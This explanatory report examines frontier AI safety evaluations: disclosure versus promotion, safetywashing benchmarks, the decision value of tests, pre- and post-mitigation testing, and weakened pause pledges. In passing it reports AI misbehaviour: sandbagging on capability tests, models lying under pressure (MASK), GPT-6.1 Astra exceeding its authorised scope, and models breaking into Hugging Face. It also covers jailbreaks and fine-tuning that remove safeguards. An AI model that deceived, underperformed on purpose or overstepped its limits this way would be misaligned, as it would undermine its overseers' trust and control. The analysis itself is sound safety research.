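Publication is also partly compulsory. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, asks them to send the regulator a full report and to publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk. Such rules can explain why a company publishes a result, but not why it describes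 the result in flattering words or repeats the number months later in an essay.

Findings of danger also have commercial costs. When OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber, it limited who could use the model's full cyber abilities. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that governments responded to Mythos Preview by seeking independent verification. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited safety concerns when he said the company would not go public in 2026. He may have had other reasons, but companies would be unlikely to cite danger as a reason to delay a share sale if talking about it were simply good for business.

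### Disclosure and promotion in one system card

To help tell disclosure from promotion, outsiders can check whether the developer publishes unfavourable results, whether it reports safeguard results beside capability results, when it publishes, and who chose the test. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview is a good case to try these checks on.

A result can be unfavourable for safety or for sales. A high score on a hazard test is bad for safety but good for sales, and a low score is the reverse. A broken safeguard is bad for both, so a developer that reports one gives stronger evidence of candour than a developer that reports an alarming capability. The Mythos card contains at least some results that would not help sell the model. According to *METR*, an entry in an independent online index of the card, METR tested a version of the model before release and found that it judged the quality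 of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. But in the same test the model also rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished machine learning task, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

Even the criticisms may have been convenient, because a developer that has to show that its model cannot yet automate AI research can use evidence of the model's poor judgement. Developers are under pressure to make their models look strong to customers, but they also have an incentive to understate capabilities so that the models stay below the thresholds in their own policies. The evidence that a model is below a threshold can be weak. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so in its February 2026 risk report the company based its finding that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers mainly on a survey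 of 16 staff, as METR pointed out in a review.

The card covers safeguards better than much of what followed it. In the abstract, Anthropic (2026) announces a "striking leap" in benchmark scores and then promises many detailed safety evaluations, so the same document contains both kinds of result. The institute's two posts on the ranges report only capabilities and include no test of whether Anthropic's safeguards would have stopped a customer who asked for such an attack. People who learned about Mythos Preview from the range results therefore saw a score that advertised the model, without the safeguard results they needed to judge the risk.

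Anthropic published the card on the day it announced the model. A promoter would do this, but so would a developer that takes disclosure seriously, and California's law requires results by the time of release, so the timing is weak evidence either way. The corrections Anthropic issued the next day are more informative, because companies rarely publish a list of errors in their advertisements. Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from Opus 4.6, and it updated the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of that group's report.

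METR and the research group Epoch AI both tested the model before release. But Anthropic also used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and one of the next day's corrections made clear that this was not the public leaderboard. A company may have good scientific reasons to adapt a public index, but readers then cannot compare the result directly with its rivals' scores. Overall, the card looks like real disclosure, although its opening is promotional.

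### What is known about motives

Anthropic would gain attention from the Mythos results whether it published them to warn people, to comply with the law or to win customers, so the attention does not show its motive. Good evidence of motive would be internal messages tying a test to a sales campaign, marketing staff choosing which hazards to measure, or a habit of dropping results that make a model look ordinary. The case against Anthropic includes none of this. It rests on wording, missing error bars and the company's obvious interest in being thought to have the strongest model.

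Anthropic's plan to sell shares increases that interest and tests the idea that danger attracts investors. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the company describes its governance as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. If it thought that danger attracted investors, it might also have stressed danger. Mowshowitz thinks it did the opposite in the prospectus, mentioning existential risk only briefly, playing the danger down "quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reads the same document differently, calling the company's effort to warn investors remarkable and citing its statement that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society".

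Both readings may be accurate, because that warning appears among nearly 100 pages of risk factors. Companies have a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong, since shareholders may sue over an undisclosed risk. A frightening risk factor is therefore poor evidence that a company wants to impress. The prospectus is some evidence against the theory that danger sells, at least to investors, but it is less relevant to customers, who are buying the model's abilities.

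A report that METR published on 5 November shows that the timing of a flattering result proves little. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which would worry regulators but please shareholders. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic had invited the evaluators in and planned to list its shares that same month. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote that the work had begun earlier in the year and that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. Anthropic also redacted the details of what was driving the speed-up. McCandlish gave both a business reason, that the details were commercially sensitive, and a safety reason, that they could help others go faster.

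METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it model access and tokens. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government. Donors and British taxpayers therefore helped to fund the tests that produced much of the most persuasive publicity for Anthropic's models, and the company's own safety spending would not include most of the cost of those tests.

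## Do safety benchmarks measure safety or general ability?

A developer can advertise a new model as safe because it beats the previous one on safety benchmarks, but the claim means little if any more capable model would have scored higher. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical test for finding the benchmarks that make this easy. Safetywashing need not be deliberate. Ren and colleagues note that people often count research as safety research simply because a safety team released it. They add that researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants.

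### From scores to a correlation

The method starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark, such as a set of exam questions or mathematics problems. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks and analysed 26 chat models separately from 27 base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate the others.

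Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the 12 benchmarks that varies most from model to model. If B is the rescaled table and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, whose squares must add up to 1, then

capability score of model i = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

with the weights chosen to give these scores the largest possible variance. This single number accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the table for chat models and 78.3% for base models. The chat models' scores run from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

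The last step is to rank the models by capability score, rank them again by a safety benchmark, and compare the two rankings. Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that higher means safer. They used Spearman's correlation, which for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The table works through a made-up example with five models and two benchmarks, where rank 5 is the most capable or the safest.

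| Model | Capability rank | Rank on benchmark X | d² | Rank on benchmark Y | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 14 |

For X, ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9, and for Y, ρ = 1 − (6 × 14)/(5 × 24) = 0.3. A developer could expect to climb the rankings on X just by building a stronger model, but that would help much less on Y. Five models are too few for a real study, because even if Y were unrelated to capability, ρ would be 0.3 or more by chance about a third of the time.

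### Which benchmarks track capability

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. These are the main results for chat models:

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers hard questions meant for research on supervising stronger AI | GPQA, QuALITY | 0.78, 0.89 |
| It recognises everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
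| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| People or AI judges like its answers | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 0.79, 0.62 |
| It copes with altered or misleading text | ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ | 0.82, 0.66, 0.46 |
| It shows little social bias | Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ (ambiguous questions) | 0.33, 0.29, −0.37 |
| It resists jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat safety training) | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
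| It behaves ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.46 to −0.53 |
| It does not just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| It lacks hazardous knowledge | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low. Their standard for a high correlation is the average between pairs of capability benchmarks, which is 0.675. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a similar figure, a median of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The 0.675 standard is slightly too lenient, because a capability score built from 12 tests contains less noise than any single test, so other benchmarks tend to correlate better with it. A stricter standard is how strongly each of the 12 capability benchmarks correlates with the capability score, which ranges from 0.62 to 0.90. Most of the high coefficients in the table meet this standard too.

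The low correlations are less certain. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings will often have a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction. The models also came from only eight families, so they were not fully independent. The results on bias are therefore compatible with no relationship.

Benchmarks that test what a model knows, such as whether it can recognise wrongdoing (ETHICS), mostly track capability. This is mostly not true of benchmarks that test how a model behaves under pressure, such as whether it does wrong when given the chance (MACHIAVELLI). On RuLES, which tests whether models obey simple rules, the correlation with capability falls from 0.42 in the basic version to 0.16 when an adversary tries to trick the model. Improvement against a red team is therefore stronger evidence of safety progress than improvement on TruthfulQA. However, Ren and colleagues warn against relying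 on the distinction between knowledge and behaviour without measuring the correlation each time.

Whether a benchmark measures safety or general ability can depend as much on its metric as on its subject. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration where lower is better, adds two terms. The first is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and the second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and its confidence is always 60%. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another model is right 95% of the time and its confidence is always 80%. Its calibration is worse, but its Brier score is better, at 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.07. Across chat models, a good Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure containing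 only the first term correlated at 0.20. Somebody who compared models by Brier score could therefore report better calibration in good faith when the newer model was only more accurate.

Developers sometimes report capability results as safety metrics despite warnings from a benchmark's creators. The bias test BBQ includes questions whose context gives away the answer, which its creators present as a contrast to the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Performance on the questions with the answer in context has a 0.77 correlation with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on these questions as safety metrics.

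A high correlation has two possible explanations, and they lead to opposite decisions about spending. Perhaps stronger models really are safer in this respect, so the problem will shrink by itself and safety money is better spent elsewhere. Or the benchmark may fail to capture the danger, and somebody should pay for a better one. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post that accompanied the paper, mentions both possibilities, but it mainly advises safety researchers to leave highly correlated properties to capability researchers, which follows the first explanation. It also concludes that abstract arguments from alignment theory are a counterproductive guide to research, which goes further than the evidence. MT-Bench is a poor test of alignment because it measures capability, but that doesn't show that the failures the theorists fear will disappear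 as models improve.

### Objections to the method

In the comments on the post, nostalgebraist argued that a benchmark is useful for safetywashing only if its score rises a lot as capability rises, which a rank correlation can't show. If five models scored 50.1, 50.2, 50.3, 50.4 and 50.5 in order of capability, the rank correlation would be 1, but the differences would be too small to advertise. adamk, one of the paper's authors, largely agreed.

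Another commenter, shash42, raised the more serious problem that more capable models also tend to be newer and may have had more safety training. A benchmark could then correlate with capability even if it measured only the effect of that training. If developers began to remove hazardous knowledge from their strongest models, the WMDP coefficients could turn positive without any change to the test. Anyone who wanted a low coefficient could also get one by choosing the right models. adamk accepted that the coefficients depend on the models and did not expect them to hold for future ones. He suggested calculating them within groups of models trained in similar ways.

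There is some evidence that release dates matter. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a leaderboard from July 2026. Among 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, so that step of the method still works on recent models. But in a related analysis, release date alone explained about half of the differences between models on the leading factor, and removing its effect cut that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. A correlation with "capability" is therefore partly a correlation with release date. This doesn't prove shash42 right, because Zhu did not study safety benchmarks and later models really are more capable.

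It is also unclear whether the main component is one ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that this component explained only about half of the variation in a broader collection of benchmarks. A weaker second component separated models that were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and mathematics, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for such scores. A single deep ability could raise performance on everything, or the abilities could be separate, with developers paying to improve them all at once because customers want them all. If the second explanation is right, safety could be another thing developers pay to improve, and a benchmark might correlate strongly with capability and still measure something on which developers had to spend money.

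### Results on newer models

The main analysis used only open models from 2023 and 2024. No known study has rerun the whole set of benchmarks on models from 2025 or 2026, so the coefficients are dated. At least one coefficient had already changed direction. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they had learned more popular misconceptions, but still larger models later did better.

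Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, come closest to an update. They first tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using two exam-style benchmarks to measure capability. More capable models were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), and capability made almost no difference to how well models resisted jailbreaks (0.08). With about 40 models, the figures were −0.16 and 0.34, though both changes could be due to chance. The 0.34 for jailbreaks has the opposite sign to the 2024 jailbreak results. More safety training for the strongest models since then could explain the difference, but the attacks and the models were also different.

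Their results also show how much such correlations depend on the metric and the models included. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether each was unsafe. Its overall accuracy, counting safe and unsafe records equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, one of the two exams. For the share of safe records that it correctly called safe, the correlation was only 0.16, though it had been 0.85 for the first nine models. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would have one too. R-Judge's official score also has a fault that correlations with capability would not reveal. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found many other measurement weaknesses.

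The broad finding that some safety properties don't improve with capability has held up better than the individual numbers. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes several of the researchers behind the original test, is designed to separate honesty from knowledge. A model is first asked a factual question neutrally, to establish what it believes, and then pressured to claim something else. A lie is a statement that contradicts the model's belief, whether or not the belief is true. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (correlation 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60).

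*PropensityBench* (2025) likewise reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. *HEARSAYBENCH* (October 2026), which tests how models handle human rights in concrete situations, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for capability, but 0.09 lower on average for avoiding harm. These benchmarks measure different things on different models, so they cannot replace the old coefficients.

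### Why a hazard test should track capability

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone do serious harm. A model that answers more questions correctly is more dangerous, so Ren and colleagues inverted the score to make higher mean safer. For biology, the correlation between capability and the number of correct answers is +0.88, which becomes −0.88 with the inverted score.

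Ren and colleagues conclude that hazard benchmarks are not prone to safetywashing. Making a model more capable worsens its WMDP score, and a developer can improve the score only by suppressing the model's knowledge or restricting its answers.

Dangerous capability evaluations usually report raw results. A high correlation between these results and general capability is a good sign, because more capable models should generally do better. If a weak model outscored a much stronger one on a cyber test, the testers should suspect that the stronger model refused tasks or sandbagged, or that they elicited its abilities poorly. On HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark, the correlation between capability and refusing or failing direct harmful requests was −0.66 for base models but only −0.18 for chat models, which have usually had some safety training. This suggests that test results should track capability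 closely before mitigations and much less closely after them, although chat training changes more than a model's willingness to refuse.

A correlation also doesn't show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which is what a developer most needs to learn from a hazard test. Spearman's formula uses only the order of the models, so all five in the example could be far below the threshold, or all far above it, and ρ would still be 0.9. adamk and colleagues accept this limit. They explain that their analysis is about "hill-climbing" benchmarks, which researchers try to improve on, and not "diagnostic" ones, which show whether a model has reached a threshold.

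If a developer spends $2 million on making a model more capable and its TruthfulQA score rises, there is good reason to leave that money out of a safety total. TruthfulQA scores correlate with general ability, so the score would probably have risen without any safety work. adamk and colleagues warn against this kind of mistake. They say that developers may have little compute for safety once AI automates AI research, and should not use it on goals that amount to maximising intelligence.

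Now suppose the developer spends the $2 million measuring how well the model can attack a network. It has paid for information about a danger, which is just as useful for safety even if stronger models score higher. The correlation between general ability and the score would be the same whether the developer then restricted access to the model, ignored the result or used it in an advertisement. The correlation can therefore show that a rising score is not safety progress, but it doesn't rule out that measuring the score was safety work.

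## When a test result changes what a developer does

Some people would count measuring a model's dangers as safety work even if the developer does nothing to reduce them, because nobody can choose a suitable safeguard without knowing how dangerous the model is. Others would count a test only if the developer has committed itself to responding to the result. Otherwise, a company could find that its model helps novices make weapons, release it unchanged, and report the cost of the test as safety spending.

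In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, accept part of each position. They think developers should probably run evaluations even when they cannot justify the assumptions behind the tests, because the results are still informative. But they would not let a developer use such results to argue that its model is safe, and they propose that regulation halt development when a test reveals unacceptable danger.

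### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. A dangerous model released without protection would do 1,000 units of harm, and a fully effective safeguard costs the equivalent of 50 units. Without a test, releasing the model unprotected does an expected 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units of harm, so always adding the safeguard is the better choice.

Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. The developer adds the safeguard only after a positive result, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125. On average, the safeguard then costs 0.125 × 50 = 6.25, and the dangerous models the test misses cost 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20. The total is 26.25 before the price of the test, so the test is worth 50 − 26.25 = 23.75.

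| What the developer does | Safeguards | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases unprotected, with or without a test | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always adds the safeguard | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Follows a test that catches 80% of dangers | 6.25 | 20 | 26.25 |
| Follows a test that catches 40% of dangers | 4.25 | 60 | 64.25 |

If the developer would release the model unprotected whatever the result, the test is worth nothing, however accurate it is.

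A developer that acts on its test results can still end up worse off than if it had no test. If weak elicitation cuts the detection rate to 40%, relying on the test costs 64.25, more than always adding the safeguard without testing. With these numbers, relying on a test is worthwhile only if it catches more than 55% of dangers. The loss comes from trusting a negative result. After the weaker test finds nothing, the chance of danger is still 6.6%, and the expected harm of about 66 is more than the safeguard costs. A developer that knew how weak the test was would add the safeguard anyway.

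Whether the test makes anybody safer depends on what the developer would have done without it. A careless developer that would have released the model unprotected cuts the expected harm from 100 to 20 by following the better test, and even the weaker test would cut it to 60. A cautious developer that would have added the safeguard anyway saves 43.75 on safeguards by following the better test, but raises the expected harm from 0 to 20. The better test is worth buying for both developers, even though it slightly increases the risk from the cautious one's model.

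The example also shows why a company might ignore bad news. After a positive result from the better test, the chance of danger is 0.08/0.125 = 64%, so releasing the model unprotected would do an expected 640 units of harm. A safeguard costing 50 is clearly worth buying. But most of the harm would fall on other people. If the company expected to bear less than about 8% of it, through lawsuits or lost customers, for example, it would save money by doing nothing. This is the best argument for a commitment made before the result comes in.

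### From a result to a tested safeguard

A developer has to compare the test result with a threshold, decide what to do, build a safeguard and test whether it works. It has to repeat the tests when the model or the available attacks change. The process can fail at any of these steps.

A developer's response to a test can go wrong from the start if the result is misleading. Barnett and Thiergart list assumptions that must hold for a negative result to be reassuring. The testers must have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, and a model that fails the test task must also be unable to do the dangerous one. They think testers may be able to justify the first assumption when the danger is a human attacker, whose methods experts can anticipate. They see no way to justify it for an AI system acting by itself, which might find a route that no human would think of.

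Tests meant to give advance warning depend on further assumptions. Developers test for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, to give themselves time to prepare. But the precursor may not be necessary for the dangerous ability, or both may appear at once. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently predict whether there will be a gap between the two, or how large it will be.

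A good result may still not show whether the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) described this problem in February, when it announced the third version of its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its models now pass most quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

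Developers can move the threshold too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records its own changes. The first version treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt by itself as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing, because it no longer thought abilities at that level needed those safeguards. In July 2026 it revised the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold now doesn't count as crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them, but other factors keep the overall pace steady. Both changes may be right, since developers learn which abilities matter, but a company whose models are approaching a threshold also has a commercial reason to revise it.

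At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on most risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. Other companies have weaker arrangements, according to the seven experts who graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. They objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

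A test result can also come too late to prevent harm from a model's use inside the company. OpenAI indicated to the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad internal use, when a result could still change the public release. This delay is a serious gap because the models that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation.

Finally, the safeguard may not work. If the one in the example prevents only 70% of the harm, the developer that follows the better test still expects a total cost of 26.25, but the true figure is 50.25, because 0.08 × 300 = 24 units of harm get past the safeguard. Only a test of the safeguard would reveal this. Anthropic aimed to build a method that would find at least as many serious jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's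 *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed in October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. This was a single comparison and the company judged its own success, but the standard was demanding.

### Measuring the danger and the safeguard together

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, examined what people miss when a developer tests only before or only after adding safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) first reviewed what developers had published. OpenAI's system card for o1 compared the two stages in some detail. Anthropic reported tests of "low-refusal" versions of its models without defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards in place. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported only results with safeguards. Meta publicly described its weapons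 testing for Llama 3.1 in one sentence, without making clear which version it had tested.

The team then ran a small study of four models that have since been superseded. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated what those versions knew from the released models' answers to about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions came from WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark discussed earlier, and are harmless enough that the models almost never refused them.

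To test the safeguards, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that someone trying to develop a chemical weapon might make. A second model kept the 39 requests it classified as unsafe. An automatic grader then judged whether each of the four models had complied. The table shows the results and the conclusions that would follow from two limits on chemistry knowledge.

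| Model | Correct answers | Complied with dangerous requests | If more than 60% correct is too dangerous | If up to 80% is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | No deployment without stronger safeguards | Deployment possible, but later models need better safeguards |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Controlled access only, with well-protected weights | Deployment possible |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Perhaps safe even with public weights | Deployment possible |
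| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Perhaps safe even with public weights | Deployment possible |

GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on knowledge, so a test of knowledge alone would not have distinguished them. Yet at the 60% limit, one needed better safeguards before any release, while the other mainly needed better security. o1 and Gemini refused about equally often, but a thief who stole o1 would have got a model with more knowledge. The study makes a good case for reporting both knowledge and refusal rates.

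The study provides little evidence about whether the models were safe. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a later summary by the same team, added a 20% limit for compliance and called both limits arbitrary. The sample was also too small to apply the 20% limit with confidence. If a model complied with 5 of the 39 requests, or 13%, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would be about 6% to 27%. GPT-4o's rate was clearly higher than those of the other three models, but the study cannot show that those three were below the limit.

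The knowledge score is a rough proxy too. Bowen and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on what a model without safeguards could do, but the multiple-choice format can inflate it, as in FUSE. The requests were also direct, with no attempt to get around a refusal. To test for such attempts, Bowen and colleagues recommend a third kind of test, which covers jailbreaks and fine-tuning to remove safeguards. Fine-tuning was a practical concern because Google then let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restrictions on the data, so a customer could easily have trained the safeguards away.

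The leading developers have since improved their testing. The Future of Life Institute reports that they now test "helpful-only" model variants, which do not refuse requests, and use scaffolds to draw out what these variants can do.

### Releases that changed

In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model would meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for a High model as a precaution. In the worked example, a developer should likewise apply a fairly cheap safeguard when a test cannot lower the estimated risk enough to justify skipping it.

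Anthropic had done much the same in May 2025, when it activated a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for its stronger models. These include classifiers, models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop them, and found it could meet the standard at reasonable cost. Both companies acted on uncertain results, but neither had to give up the product. The two cases are good evidence that a threshold can get a developer to add safeguards, but weaker evidence that it can get one to stop.

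OpenAI applied its policy at a higher capability level with GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported in August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cyber, and had paused internal work on it that did not meet strengthened controls. This fits the policy, which requires safeguards during development for a Critical model. In September OpenAI confirmed the designation and released the model, but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a capability result meeting a threshold and leading to a restriction. OpenAI also gave up revenue, since some customers would have paid for the restricted abilities.

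OpenAI went further with the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and shelved its planned October release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The results probably seemed more alarming because the model was so capable, but the tests measured alignment, so the cancellation is mainly evidence for the value of alignment testing rather than of dangerous capability evaluations.

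A developer may accept a costly delay without a test result prompting it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company wanted six more weeks for staffing and technical changes, including better protection for its weights, and was moving technical staff to safety work. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no security or safety risk had prompted the delay. If so, no test result triggered this mitigation, and anyone who judged Anthropic's evaluations by how often it delayed a model would be wrong to count this delay in the evaluations' favour.

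### What the policies still promise

Anthropic's voluntary delay came nine months after it gave up a firmer commitment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safeguards required at each capability level and committed the company to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive explained the change by saying unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic also cited ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security requirements that a single company might not be able to meet.

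In version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

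These promises cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A result showing that a model could help make biological weapons would not by itself trigger either promise. For that danger, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its competitors do. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it also remains free to pause in other circumstances, but the company would decide at the time whether to do so.

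The argument about competitors is partly right. If other companies offer equally dangerous models without safeguards, an attacker can use one of those, so a safeguard on Anthropic's model prevents less harm. In the example, a positive result means an expected harm of 640. If 90% of that would happen anyway through other companies' models, a safeguard would still prevent 64 units of harm, more than its cost of 50. A pause that cost 500 would be worth it only if it prevented at least 78% of the harm. The argument therefore supports making expensive pauses conditional on what competitors do, but it is a much weaker reason to skip cheap safeguards. Anthropic's policy broadly follows this distinction.

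Each company that agrees to pause only if others do gives them a reason to set the same condition. If every company waits for the others, none may pause, even when all would prefer a joint pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and one reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

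It is debatable whether these policies were originally meant to include an exception for when competitors press ahead. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter quoted an earlier piece that described commitments to have certain mitigations in place once a model had a given ability, and to delay if necessary. The commenter thought it would be odd to read this as letting a company continue whenever others did, but noted that the same piece included a concern about responsible companies restraining themselves while others did not.

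In summer 2026, the institute graded Anthropic's safety framework B−, OpenAI's C+, Google DeepMind's C, Meta's C− and xAI's D. The other four companies had published no framework. Reviewers complained that few thresholds were quantitative, so outsiders could not tell what evidence would lead to stronger safeguards. The grades are based on documents and companies' own answers up to 3 June, and each reviewer chose how to weight them. The grades are a better measure of what companies have promised than of what they will do. OpenAI, for example, got only a C+ but restricted one model and shelved another within four months of 3 June.

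The promises had gaps before the recent retreat. In December 2025, METR found that all twelve published policies included deployment safeguards, but only nine included conditions for halting deployment and only eight included conditions for halting development. California now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which gives the promises some legal force. But each developer writes its own framework, and Anthropic handles its legal obligations in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

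### When no action is the right response

In the worked example, the test result is negative 87.5% of the time, and the developer then releases the model without a safeguard. For the cautious developer, all of the test's value comes from these negative results, because a positive result leads it to do what it would have done without the test. A rule that counted a test only when a safeguard followed would therefore exclude the results that give the test its value, and it would also reward false alarms.

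A test result can also be useful for later models. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should test refusals even when a model has no dangerous abilities, because its successor may have them and may depend on similar safeguards. GPT-4o's knowledge was acceptable under the 80% limit, but its compliance with half of the dangerous requests would have been a warning to improve the safeguards before a more capable successor arrived. OpenAI had such a warning about biology before it released ChatGPT agent. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that models like deep research, an earlier product, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices with known biological threats when tested without safeguards.

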